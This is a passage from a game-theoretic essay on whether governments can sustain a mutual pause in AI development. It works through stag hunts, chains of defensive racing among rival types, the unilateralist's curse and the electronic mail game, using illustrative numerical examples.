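If conditional states pause, the only rivals that race are undeterrable ones, so p is the probability of facing one. A mutual pause between conditional states is therefore an equilibrium when p is at most 10% and fails above that. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) prove the same result for stag hunts in general.

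They add that trust has to run in both directions in an AI race. Suppose everybody knows that state A is conditional, but there is a 20% chance that B is undeterrable. Both will race despite A's good reputation, even if B is in fact conditional, just as Schelling's safer player and his dangerous one both attack.

The probability also need not be accurate. The result is the same whether 20% is the true chance that B is undeterrable or only what A believes, for whatever reason, as long as both know about the belief. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think a history of conflict is often the crucial source of such beliefs, and cite studies that found lower trust among Africans whose ethnic groups had suffered slave raids, or who had lived through recent ethnic violence. Those studies measured individuals' trust in other people, not governments' estimates of rivals, but they make it plausible that a government's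 estimate would depend more on past wars than on anything its rival has done about AI.

### Greedy states and security seekers

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) models an arms race in which states are unsure whether their rivals are greedy and want war, or are security seekers and want peace. Baliga and Sjöström observe that security seekers in this model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough, which they attribute to the model having only a few sharply distinct types. If security seekers differed in how much risk they tolerated, the most nervous might race over a 1% chance that a rival is greedy, and that would give the others more to fear.

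In Kydd's model, states also collect intelligence about each other, and it is sometimes wrong. A security seeker may therefore be trusting or fearful, depending on what its spies have told it. In an invented example, a rival has a 5% chance of being undeterrable, and intelligence identifies its type correctly 80% of the time. Intelligence will correctly label the rival undeterrable in 4% of all cases (0.05 × 0.8) and wrongly do so in 19% (0.95 × 0.2). After such a report, the chance that the rival really is undeterrable is 4 ÷ 23, or about 17%. That is above the tolerance of 10%, so a single report is enough to end the pause, even though it is probably false.

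The model has two rounds. States can build arms only in the first, and each state learns something about its rival from what the rival builds. Kydd showed that an unbiased state can be right to grow more afraid when another builds arms, a reaction that people had often blamed on psychological bias. Some security seekers hold back, so a state that builds is more likely to be greedy. He also found that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to show that they mean no harm by not building.

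Kydd notes that two security seekers risk fighting each other only if striking first gives an advantage. If a state gives up nothing by waiting, its loss in the formula is 0 and its tolerance is 100%. An AI race resembles Kydd's dangerous case to the extent that a head start is valuable, and the loss of 9 represents that value.

In a later book, Kydd concluded that conflicts between two security seekers are probably a small share of conflicts, especially where information is improving. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this for rivals that deal with each other repeatedly.

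### The equilibrium that never goes away

A probability below the tolerance makes a mutual pause possible but does not guarantee one, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium whether the probability is 9%, 1% or zero.

Game theorists often ignore this second equilibrium. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a later two-round game of Kydd's in which a peaceful player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for betraying a cooperator, 0 if both refuse and −1 for being betrayed. Cooperating instead of refusing gains the player 1 if the other cooperates and loses it 1 if the other refuses, so in a single round its tolerance would be 50%. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that general refusal in both rounds is an equilibrium whatever the level of trust. Like Kydd, they set it aside, because they find it unrealistic that players who trust each other enough would settle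 on the worse outcome. They add that cooperation in the first round helps the players coordinate in the second.

That argument is reasonable for players who can begin with small stakes. It is weaker for two governments that must decide about AI at the same moment with everything at stake, and weaker still if their tolerance is 10% rather than 50%. If a state in the running example sees a 5% chance that its rival is undeterrable, that alone takes up half its tolerance. The state will then race if it sees more than about a 5% chance (0.05 ÷ 0.95) that a *conditional* rival will race, whether out of nervousness or because that rival expects the worst. The tolerance is therefore best read as an upper limit on the chance of an undeterrable rival, and a pause can fail when that chance is well below it.

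### What raises and lowers the limit

Jervis argued in 1978 that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain. The formula gives the size of such effects. Each row below changes one payoff in the running example.

| Change | Gain | Loss | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Pausing while the rival races: −98 instead of −8 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
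| Racing alone: 9.9 instead of 9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Both pause: 12 instead of 10 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Both race: −5 instead of 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

If the payoff for being overtaken falls to −998, the tolerance is 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the loss grows without limit. A state that thinks being overtaken would end its independence may race even if it has only a very small doubt about its rival. A slightly more tempting lead has much the same effect, because a state then gains little from a mutual pause compared with taking the lead. The last row shows that a worse mutual race makes the pause more stable, because a state that fears its rival will race has less to gain by racing too. Inspection can also raise the tolerance if it exposes a racing rival early enough to limit the loss.

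Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how these quantities might combine in a race to superintelligence. They do not calculate tolerances, but we can do so using their formula for expected payoffs. In the table, the two states are level and the winner takes everything. C is the loss from uncontrolled AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and σ is how much luck affects who wins.

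| Cost of uncontrolled AI (C) | Tolerance if σ = 0.1 | Tolerance if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (undeterrable) | 30% |
| 1.7 | 6% | 81% |
| 2 | 21% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% (cautious) |

Suppose C = 2 and σ = 0.1. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.50 and racing 0.45, so pausing is better by 0.05. If the rival races, pausing is worth −0.06 and racing 0.125, so pausing is worse by 0.19. The tolerance, the probability of a racing rival above which racing is better, is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.19), or 21%.

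A 10% chance of an undeterrable rival would end a pause between two states with C = 1.7 but not between two states with C = 2, although the two pairs hardly differ in how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If luck plays a larger part, neither pause is at much risk. Without estimates of C and σ for real governments, we can't use the model to tell whether a 5% or a 10% chance would end a pause between them. But a state tolerates only a small chance of an undeterrable rival if its C is in a narrow band just above the point at which it would race regardless. A state that thinks a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good would keep to a pause despite a great deal of doubt about its rival.

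This changes if a state dreads defeat more than the model allows, so that W is above 1. The tolerance depends only on the ratio of 1 + C to W, where 1 + C is how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe win, and W is how much worse defeat is than a safe win. With C = 5, doubling W from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerance from 80% to 21%. At a W of about 2.3, the tolerance reaches zero, which never quite happens in the running example, and the state is undeterrable.

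### Several rivals

The calculations so far involve one rival. Roussel and colleagues defend modeling only two states by arguing that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. They accept that more states may become able to build superintelligence, and expect that this would narrow the conditions under which pausing is rational.

If there are six states, each has five rivals, and one racing rival is enough to inflict the full loss. If each rival is independently 3% likely to be undeterrable, the chance that all five are conditional is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that at least one is undeterrable. With a tolerance of 10%, conditional states would pause with up to three such rivals (8.7%), but not with four (11.5%) or five. They would pause with five only if each were at most about 2.1% likely to be undeterrable.

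As in the two-state case, the race starts even if no state is of the feared type. There is an 83% chance that all six states are conditional, and they race even then.

The 14% figure holds only if the states' types are independent. If they have a common cause, such as a scientific report that persuades every government that the danger is small, the undeterrable types will tend to appear together. The chance of at least one is then lower, falling to 3% if the five rivals are always of the same type. The calculation also counts every rival equally, although one too far behind to win does little harm by racing.

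### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same calculation for a group whose members all mean well. Any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as releasing a chemical into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Each wants the step taken only if it would do good overall, but estimates its value with some random error. A harmful step will therefore still happen if just one member is optimistic enough. If each has a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In an example where each member is wrong about 16% of the time, the chance reaches about 50% with four members.

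Bostrom and colleagues point out that the argument also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Examples include a treaty that all its signatories must ratify and a pause that one racing state can break.

In the unilateralist's curse, the optimist does the damage while the others stand by. If each of six members has a 3% chance of error, there is a 17% chance that somebody acts. In an AI race, conditional states respond to the mere possibility of an undeterrable rival. If each of six states has a 3% chance of being undeterrable, and the conditional states tolerate at most a 10% chance of facing such a rival, all six are certain to race.

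They also differ in their remedies. Nobody in the curse acts out of self-interest, so the remedy is for each member to distrust its own optimism. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each member of a group of two should act only if it estimates the benefit at 0.54 or more, on a scale where a typical error is 1. In a group of four, the threshold is 1. Members can also agree to a majority vote or defer to an existing institution. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who stopped research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference could agree on safety rules the following year. The halt held, but those scientists did not fear that a colleague who kept working would conquer them.

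This cure could work on a government that races because it doubts the danger. If most other governments able to build the technology are more worried, the doubter has some reason to think its own estimate is mistaken. The cure does nothing for a government that knows the danger and wants supremacy anyway. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a nation that votes on cooling the planet while resolved to go ahead whatever the result, and see a case for excluding it from the vote. Excluding such a state from a vote on AI would not stop it from racing. A conditional state also has no error to correct, since it races because it has judged the odds correctly.

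Bostrom and colleagues count the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat as a historical example of possible unilateralism, but he arguably also behaved as a conditional type, holding back until the chance of a racing rival seemed too high. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having come to believe he had overestimated the German threat.

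### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Some theorists would say that any probability is enough to end a pause. According to Yoder and Haynes, offensive realists believe that the lack of a world government forces states to compete for power, and that a state must guard against exploitation however unlikely it is. Critics of offensive realism reply that gambling on cooperation can be less risky than provoking a hostile spiral with a rival that may be peaceful.

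In the formula, the tolerance falls towards zero as the loss from being overtaken grows, which seems at first to favour the realists. If domination by a rival would be terrible enough, even a one-in-a-million chance that the rival is undeterrable would justify racing. The usual objection is that this argument proves too much, because almost any policy carries some tiny chance of disaster, and a large enough disaster would rule out all of them.

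The objection is especially strong in an AI race, because racing can itself cause a disaster. Suppose two states are level in the model of Roussel and colleagues, σ is 0.1, and there is a 1% chance that the rival is undeterrable. If the state races instead of pausing, the chance that an undeterrable rival wins safely falls from about 0.7% to 0.4%, but the chance of a catastrophe rises from about 0.1% to 12%. If protection against undeterrable rivals were the only benefit, racing would be worth it only if defeat were about 45 times as bad as catastrophe, with both measured against a safe win. Racing also makes a pausing rival less likely to win, but that would be a benefit even if the state were sure that its rival was conditional.

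Making the stakes larger does not change this. If defeat and catastrophe both become a thousand times worse, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the tolerance. If a state treated defeat as infinitely bad, any chance of defeat would justify racing. But the state would have to explain why human extinction is not infinitely bad too. If extinction is infinitely bad, the same reasoning implies that any added chance of it would justify pausing. If both are infinitely bad, comparing expected losses gives no answer.

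The argument for racing is stronger if a government thinks that racing adds very little danger. It may then tolerate no more than a 1% chance that its rival is undeterrable, or even less. Whether it pauses may depend on whether it puts the chance of an undeterrable rival at 0.5% or 2%.

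## How a rare type can set off a chain of defensive racing

The calculations so far gave every conditional state the same tolerance, but real governments would differ. One might keep to a pause despite a 40% chance that its rival is racing, while another might abandon it at 1%. An undeterrable type, however rare, gives the most nervous conditional states a reason to race. The chance that these nervous states will race may then alarm others that would have tolerated the undeterrable type alone.

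Defensive racing resembles a bank run, in which a depositor who doesn't need her money will still withdraw it if she expects others to, because the bank cannot pay everybody. Baliga and Sjöström use this comparison to introduce their 2004 paper, which shows how far such fear can spread between two states.

### Payoffs and types

Two states choose at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If building stands for racing and holding back for pausing, the payoffs to a state are:

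| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| State races | −c | μ − c |
| State pauses | −d | 0 |

Here c is the state's loss from racing, μ is the value of a lead, and d is the state's loss from pausing while the rival races. In an AI race, c would consist largely of the extra risk of catastrophe. The running example fits this form once 10 is subtracted from each payoff, which changes nobody's choice. The payoffs become 0, −1, −9 and −18, so c is 9, μ is 8 and d is 18.

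Each state knows its own cost c but not its rival's, and both know everything else. The two costs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is c or lower. Costs run from 0 to a maximum, c̄, and every range of values in between has positive probability. The maximum is below d, so the model has no cautious types, and even the most reluctant state would race if it were sure that its rival was racing. A state with c below μ is undeterrable, because it gains from racing alone. Baliga and Sjöström are mainly interested in a small μ, which makes undeterrable types rare and the game almost certainly a stag hunt.

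If the rival races with probability p, racing is worth (1 − p)μ − c and pausing is worth −pd. The state races if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

Its tolerance is therefore (c − μ) ÷ (d − μ). If μ is 1 and d is 100, a state with a cost of 20 has a tolerance of 19%, and a state with a cost of 2 has a tolerance of 1%.

### From 1% to 100%

Suppose that 1% of types are undeterrable and that the tolerances of the other 99% are spread evenly from 0 to 90%. (The numerical examples from here on are illustrative and don't come from the paper.)

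- The undeterrable types race, so each state expects its rival to race with a probability of at least 1%.
- Conditional types with a tolerance below 1% will not accept that risk, so they race too. They make up 1.1% of all types, which raises the expected probability to 2.1%.
- Types with a tolerance between 1% and 2.1% now race as well, which raises it to 3.3%.
- The next round raises it to 4.6%, and the one after that to 6.1%.

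Each round adds 1.1 times as many types as the round before. Expected racing passes 50% after 18 rounds and reaches 100% after 25.

Each government works through these rounds of reasoning before acting, and then both race at once. A government with a tolerance of 80% would have paused if it had thought its rival equally likely to pause or race, but it races too because it concludes that no type of rival would pause. In 98% of pairings (0.99 × 0.99), neither state is undeterrable, and both would have preferred a mutual pause.

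### The multiplier condition

The chain stops if some round adds nobody new. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* rules this out:

F(c) × d ≥ c for every c from 0 to c̄.

Dividing by d gives F(c) ≥ c ÷ d. When μ is small, c ÷ d is almost exactly the tolerance of a state with cost c, so at least 10% of types must have a tolerance of 10% or less, at least half must have a tolerance of 50% or less, and so on for every percentage. In the example above, the shares are 12% and 56%.

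Baliga and Sjöström proved that if the condition holds, the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium for any μ above zero is one in which every type races. If the condition fails, there is also an equilibrium in which some types pause, provided μ is small enough.

The proof is short. Universal racing is always an equilibrium, because c̄ is below d. Suppose there were another, in which some types pause. A state with a low cost has more reason to race than a state with a high one, so there would be a borderline cost, c\*, at which a state is indifferent. All types with lower costs race, so the borderline state faces a racing rival with probability F(c\*). Indifference then means that

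c\* = (1 − F(c\*)) × μ + F(c\*) × d.

F(c\*) is below 1 because some types pause, and μ is above zero, so the first term on the right is positive. That makes c\* larger than F(c\*) × d, which contradicts the multiplier condition, so no such borderline exists. The same contradiction follows if the two states have different borderlines, because the state with the lower one faces at least as much racing as it would if both had the lower one.

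If the condition fails, some cost c′ is larger than F(c′) × d. When μ is small enough, a state with cost c′ prefers to pause if only states with lower costs race, so the chain stops at or before c′.

If the condition holds, every type races whenever μ is above zero, however small it is. Making undeterrable types rarer only adds rounds to the reasoning that leads to this outcome. If μ were exactly zero, there would be no undeterrable types, and universal pausing would be an equilibrium.

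### The types next to undeterrable

If the undeterrable share stays at 1% but the other types' tolerances are spread evenly from 5% to 100% instead of from 0 to 90%, the chain stops at once. The undeterrable types still race, but every conditional type has a tolerance of at least 5%, so a 1% risk doesn't lead any of them to race.

| Undeterrable types | Tolerances of the other types | Racing reached by the chain |
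|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 to 90% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0 to 90% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% to 100% | 1% |
| 4.9% | 5% to 100% | 4.9% |

The average tolerance of conditional states is similar in the two cases, at 45% in one and 52.5% in the other. The outcome depends on whether any conditional types have tolerances close to zero. If some do, an undeterrable share of 0.1% is enough to start a universal race, though the chain takes 45 rounds instead of 25. If the lowest tolerance is 5%, conditional states can keep pausing even with an undeterrable share of 4.9%. Universal racing is still an equilibrium in the last two rows, but it is no longer the only outcome the reasoning allows.

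If this is right, a diplomat trying to protect a pause may do better by calming the most nervous government than by trying to convert a fanatical one. Raising the lowest tolerances from 0 to 5%, for example by reducing what a state would lose if its rival raced ahead, stops the chain without changing any undeterrable type. But whether the pause holds then depends on rare types at the edge of the distribution, which are the hardest to estimate.

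Roussel and colleagues don't consider private types, but extending their model gives some idea of what the condition would require in a race to superintelligence. With two level states, a winner who takes everything and σ at 0.1, the chain would reach every type only if at least a tenth of possible rivals had a C (the cost of uncontrolled AI, where a safe win is worth 1) below about 1.8, half had a C below 2.9, and three quarters had a C below 4.5. If C were instead spread evenly from 1.5 to 8.8, about 1.2% of types would be undeterrable and the chain would stop at 1.6%, because tolerance rises so steeply just above the undeterrable range that few types are nervous enough to continue it. Whether real governments are closer to the even spread or to the lower one is unknown.

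### Why a few sharply distinct types may stay calm

Kydd's model has only a few types of state, which leaves a gap between the greedy states and the rest, like the gap between 0 and 5% in the example above. This gap is why security seekers in his model can remain restrained when greedy states are rare.

A model with few types can still produce a chain if the gaps between their tolerances are small. Suppose that 1% of types are undeterrable, 2% have a tolerance of 0.5%, 5% have a tolerance of 2.5%, and 92% have a tolerance of 7%. Expected racing rises from 1% to 3%, then 8%, then 100%. If the 2% and 5% groups also had a tolerance of 7%, the majority would pause. Kydd's finding and the multiplier condition are therefore compatible. The chain needs a type at each step whose tolerance is lower than the racing already expected, and a continuous range of costs starting at zero makes such types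 more likely.

### Harsanyi's purification theorem

Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem seems harder to reconcile with the result. It concerns what happens when players in a game with known payoffs become slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Harsanyi showed that, when the players' types are independent, each equilibrium of the original game is the limit of equilibria of the uncertain games as the uncertainty shrinks. The mutual pause is an equilibrium of the ordinary stag hunt, so it should survive a little doubt. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find that it vanishes even when the chance of an undeterrable type is close to zero.

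Harsanyi shrinks all the uncertainty until almost every type has nearly the same payoffs, while Baliga and Sjöström shrink only μ and leave the costs as widely spread as before. To check that the two results are compatible, they suppose that nearly all types have costs close to one value. Few types then have costs well below that value, so the multiplier condition fails and the mutual pause survives. For instance, if 99% of types have a tolerance between 15% and 25%, at most 1% can have a tolerance of 10% or less, far short of the 10% of types that the condition requires.

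The chain therefore needs wide uncertainty about the size of payoffs, even when states are almost certain of their order. In the example that ends in universal racing, each state is 99% sure that its rival ranks the outcomes as in a stag hunt. When μ is 1 and d is 100, a cost of 2 and a cost of 89 both produce this order, but a state's tolerance is 1% at the lower cost and 89% at the higher one.

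In their later survey, Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for a single equilibrium that applies to games of chicken as well as stag hunts. Types must not be too densely packed anywhere. In a stag hunt, every band of tolerances one percentage point wide must contain less than 1% of types. Tolerances from 0 to 100% then account for less than 100% of types, so some types must be undeterrable or cautious. If none are cautious, every type races.

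The closer ordinary states are to being undeterrable, the less uncertainty is needed to set off defensive racing. If a typical state has a tolerance of 50%, the range of plausible rivals must be very broad before it includes many types with a tolerance near zero. If a typical state has a tolerance of 3%, a modest range is enough.

### Independent types and a known distribution

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the danger with past rivalries, including the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the competition between India and Pakistan. In 1999, an American research institute reported that Indians often said Pakistan understood that India had no hostile intentions toward it, while many Pakistanis thought an Indian attack could threaten their country's survival. Such cases make mutual fear plausible as a cause of arms races. They don't show how those governments' types were distributed,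 so they don't test the multiplier condition. For AI, we can only ask how well the assumptions fit.

The argument assumes that a rival's type is independent of one's own. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption for weapons by noting that a country's type depends on things that differ between countries, such as a leader's taste for prestige, the demands of an important constituency, access to expertise, and other uses for the money. Governments in an AI race differ in the same ways. But they also read much of the same research on how dangerous AI is, so a government that finds the danger small has some reason to think its rival does too.

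Correlation of this kind does not by itself restore the mutual pause as an equilibrium. *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection* (Ui 2001) studies games with two equilibria in which each player's payoffs receive random private disturbances, and finds that correlation between the disturbances reduces the variance needed to leave a single equilibrium. In one example, a variance above 0.72 is enough if the disturbances are independent, above 0.24 if their correlation is 0.5, and above 0.04 if it is 0.9. However, the disturbances in this model can make either action dominant, and some types choose each action in the single equilibrium. Correlation can therefore make the outcome easier to predict without making every type race, because a state that is worried about AI will expect its rival to be worried too.

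The model also assumes that both states know the distribution their types are drawn from. For AI, two experts could agree that 1% of possible rivals are undeterrable and still disagree about whether the lowest tolerance among the others is 0 or 5%. If governments disagree about this, each has to consider how many nervous types its rival thinks there are. A government that believes tolerances start at 5% will pause if it is confident that its rival believes the same, and may race if it is not. Neither a race nor a pause is certain once this assumption fails.

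Baliga and Sjöström show that this contagion can't occur if one state's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that state A has a tolerance of 20%, and B is drawn from the distribution with tolerances from 0 to 90%. If B's conditional types expect A to pause, they pause. A then faces only the 1% chance that B is undeterrable, so A pauses too. A pausing along with B's conditional types is therefore an equilibrium whenever A's known tolerance is above 1%, which is true of 98% of possible A's. In the earlier case, both states raced without any chain, even though everybody knew that A was conditional, because the chance that B was undeterrable was already above A's tolerance. An open political system in one country might therefore stop fear from spreading, though it can't protect that country from a rival that is too likely to be undeterrable.

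### One choice, made without seeing the other

In the model, each state chooses only once. In practice, AI development takes years, and a government that has paused can start again if it finds that its rival is racing. This reduces d, the harm from pausing while the rival races.

If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 90, μ is 1 and d is 100, about 1.1% of types are undeterrable, and the chain ends with everybody racing. If the chance to restart cuts d from 100 to 80, the multiplier condition fails and the chain stops when 9% of types race. That reduction depends on the paused state noticing in time that its rival is racing, and being able to catch up. If a short head start decides the whole contest, modelling the decision as a single choice is a fair approximation, and d may be very large.

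*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop if its rival did. This is because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

The model then adds delays in seeing a rival stop and a "crazy type" that never stops, which is close to an undeterrable type. It covers the case where rational firms would always prefer to stop if their rivals did too. When firms have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. When trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever becomes very small in every equilibrium.

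A rare crazy type therefore does little damage in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas a rare undeterrable type can make restraint collapse in Baliga and Sjöström's. This is partly because of observation, but also because Fudenberg and Koh have only one rational type and one crazy type, with no nervous types in between who might race out of fear and lead others to do the same. Their result shows that restraint can survive a small chance of a reckless rival when choices unfold over time, but not that restraint would survive a continuous range of rival types.

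*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and have no hidden preferences. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Being able to change course makes restraint possible at those levels but doesn't guarantee it.

### States that would pause against a racing rival

Baliga and Sjöström assume that pausing while the rival races is the worst outcome for every type. In their payoffs, this is the same as assuming no cautious types, since both mean that −d is below −c. The assumption can fail if racing is very costly or being overtaken is not so bad.

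Racing may be too costly if it adds to the risk of a catastrophe that the state fears more than defeat, as it does for the cautious types in Roussel and colleagues' model. Even a modest share of such states can halt the chain. Keep 1% of types undeterrable, make some of the others cautious, and spread the tolerances of the rest evenly from 0 to 90%:

| Cautious types | Types that race in equilibrium |
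|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 8% |

With 10% cautious types, every conditional type still races, but with 15%, most pause. Universal racing is also no longer an equilibrium, because a conditional state with a tolerance just under 90% knows that at least 15% of its possible rivals will pause, so it pauses too. That reassures states with slightly lower tolerances, and pausing spreads downwards from the cautious types, just as racing spreads upwards from the undeterrable ones.

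The cancellation effect that Tan describes is a reason to doubt that cautious types exist. Where it applies, the chain of defensive racing can continue to its end. But if two racing states are much more dangerous than one, because each pushes the other to skip tests, some states will prefer to pause.

A mutual race might be so dangerous that most states would rather give way than join it. The game would then be chicken, and no chain of defensive racing could form, because each state would become less willing to race as its rival became more likely to. According to Baliga and Sjöström's survey, aggression in chicken comes from a lack of fear, so a government might still race because it expected its rival to back down.

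Being overtaken might also be less harmful than the model assumes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage and privately knows whether it would prefer to use it to violate another state's sovereignty. If it would not, the weaker state loses little. Suppose a state that pauses while its rival races loses 100 if the rival exploits its lead and nothing otherwise. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival would not exploit its lead, the expected loss, d, is 80 instead of 100, and with costs spread evenly from 0 to 90 the chain again stops at 9%.

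Baliga and Sjöström assign the same loss, d, to a state that pauses while its rival races, whatever the rival's motive. This assumption matters more as the chain grows. At the start, the only racers are undeterrable, and many of them may want domination. By the end, nearly all are conditional states that race out of fear and would have preferred a mutual pause. If a frightened winner is less likely to exploit its lead than one that wants domination, each new frightened racer adds less to its rivals' fear than the model assumes. But a frightened state's AI system can escape control just as easily, and a paused state would still bear that risk.

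### More than two states

The model has two states, and adding more can start a chain that would not otherwise start. In the earlier distribution, 1% of types are undeterrable and the others have tolerances from 5% to 100%. If a single racing rival is enough to inflict the full harm, each state in a group of six faces a 4.9% chance that at least one of its five rivals is undeterrable. That is just below the lowest tolerance, so conditional states can still pause.

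With seven states, each has a 5.9% chance of facing at least one racer, and the most nervous conditional types race. This raises the probability that any given state races from 1% to 1.9%, and each state's chance of facing at least one racer among its six rivals to 11%. Over the next rounds, the probability that any given state races rises to 7%, 33% and 90%, and then every type races. The seventh state need not be reckless to have this effect, since it is drawn from the same distribution as the others.

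## Doubt about what the rival believes

The chain of defensive racing depended on some conditional states having a tolerance close to zero. Suppose instead that every conditional state has the running example's tolerance of 10%. Suppose also that everyone knows that state B is conditional, and that state A has only a 1% chance of being undeterrable. That risk is low enough for B to pause, and a conditional A can count on B to do so.

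The pause can still fail if A is unsure what B believes. A may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that B has received an alarming intelligence report about A. A would then expect B to race and would race too, even though both are conditional. Even if no such report exists, B may race because it guesses that A suspects one. Game theorists use the term *higher-order uncertainty* for a state's uncertainty about what its rival believes, including what the rival believes about the state's own beliefs.

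### The electronic mail game

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, introduce the problem with two generals on separate hilltops above an enemy. The first learns that the enemy is unprepared. If both attack at dawn they win, but a general who attacks alone loses. The first sends a messenger to tell the second, but the messenger may never arrive. The second sends back a confirmation but cannot tell whether it got through, so the first has to confirm the confirmation. If neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too, no number of messengers is enough.

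*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that generals who accept some risk may do no better. In a version of the game adapted to the running example, A's computer sends B's computer a message if A is conditional. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. The governments cannot interfere with the exchange. Each sees only what its own computer has sent and received, and then pauses or races.

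- B has received nothing. Either A is undeterrable (1%), or A is conditional and its message got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99%). The chance that A is undeterrable is therefore 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 50%. B tolerates 10%, so it races.
- A is conditional and has received no confirmation. Either its own message got lost, or B's reply did. The odds are again about 50%, and if A's message got lost, B has received nothing and will race. So A races.
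- B has received A's first message and nothing since. B now knows that A is conditional. But there is a 50% chance that B's confirmation got lost, in which case A will race. So B races.

The same step applies after any number of messages. A government that has heard nothing further always thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message was lost, which would leave its rival in a position in which the previous step showed it would race. In the only equilibrium, both states always race. Yet if A is conditional, 99 messages get through on average before one is lost. By then each government knows that both are conditional, knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels.

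With no messages, B would face only the original 1% doubt, and the pause could hold. Exchanging messages gives B correct information nearly every time, but it also makes a missing reply a reason for alarm, and one side is always left without a reply. Everyone still knows B's preferences, but the computers have given B private information that A has to guess.

According to Morris and Shin, the generals fail because they cannot bind themselves in advance and because each would rather the other attacked alone than attack alone himself. If both followed orders, a commander could tell the first to attack whenever the enemy was unprepared and the second to attack once he had received one message. In the AI example, the same plan would produce a mutual pause 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), but it fails because a conditional A that has heard nothing back would not follow it.

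### One message instead of a hundred

As Morris and Shin point out, only foolish generals would keep confirming each other's messages. If the first general sends one message and both know that there will be no reply, an attack is an equilibrium again. In the AI example, A is 99% sure that B has received its message, B pauses if it has received it, and both pause 98% of the time.

A longer exchange can also work if it has a known end, because whoever sends the final message expects no answer and has only a 1% doubt that it arrived. But the sender of any earlier message still faces the 50% doubt, so the states can pause only if the exchange reaches its end. This becomes less likely as the limit rises, because each extra confirmation can also fail. By this text's calculation, both states pause 90% of the time if the limit is ten messages and 36% of the time if it is a hundred.

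A mediator can also help the players coordinate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that they can do so if the mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. But according to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing, and with a larger number of players who meet publicly but never all together. It may even hold when the players can choose whether to send a message.

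Morris and Shin also describe a version in which every message arrives, but some take slightly longer than others. Each general waits until he is fairly sure that the other has started, and since both wait, neither starts. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a date, which the generals cannot do because their clocks are not synchronized.

### How much shared confidence is enough

A fact is *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Governments almost never have common knowledge of each other's aims. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied a weaker condition called *common p-belief*, in which everybody believes a fact with probability at least p, everybody believes with probability at least p that everybody does, and so on.

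The level of p needed for a pause depends on how much risk a state tolerates. A state that tolerates a 10% chance that its rival races has to be 90% sure that the rival will pause. If it is common 90%-belief that both states are conditional, a mutual pause is an equilibrium, because each state can pause exactly when this common belief holds and be at least 90% sure that the other is doing the same.

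In the electronic mail game, however many messages get through, it is never common p-belief that A is conditional for any p of 50% or more. If the exchange is limited to a single message and it gets through, this is common 99%-belief. The results differ because, as Monderer and Samet showed, shared confidence must rest on an event that everybody is nearly sure about whenever it happens. A treaty signed on television is such an event, since each government can be confident that the other saw it, unlike the arrival of a fortieth confirmation, whose sender does not know whether it arrived.

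Morris showed in a later paper that two people can be very sure of a fact, very sure that the other is sure, and so on through every level, and still lack common p-belief for any p above 50%. A government might be 90% sure that its rival trusts it, and 90% sure that the rival knows it is trusted, without being 90% sure that both are true.

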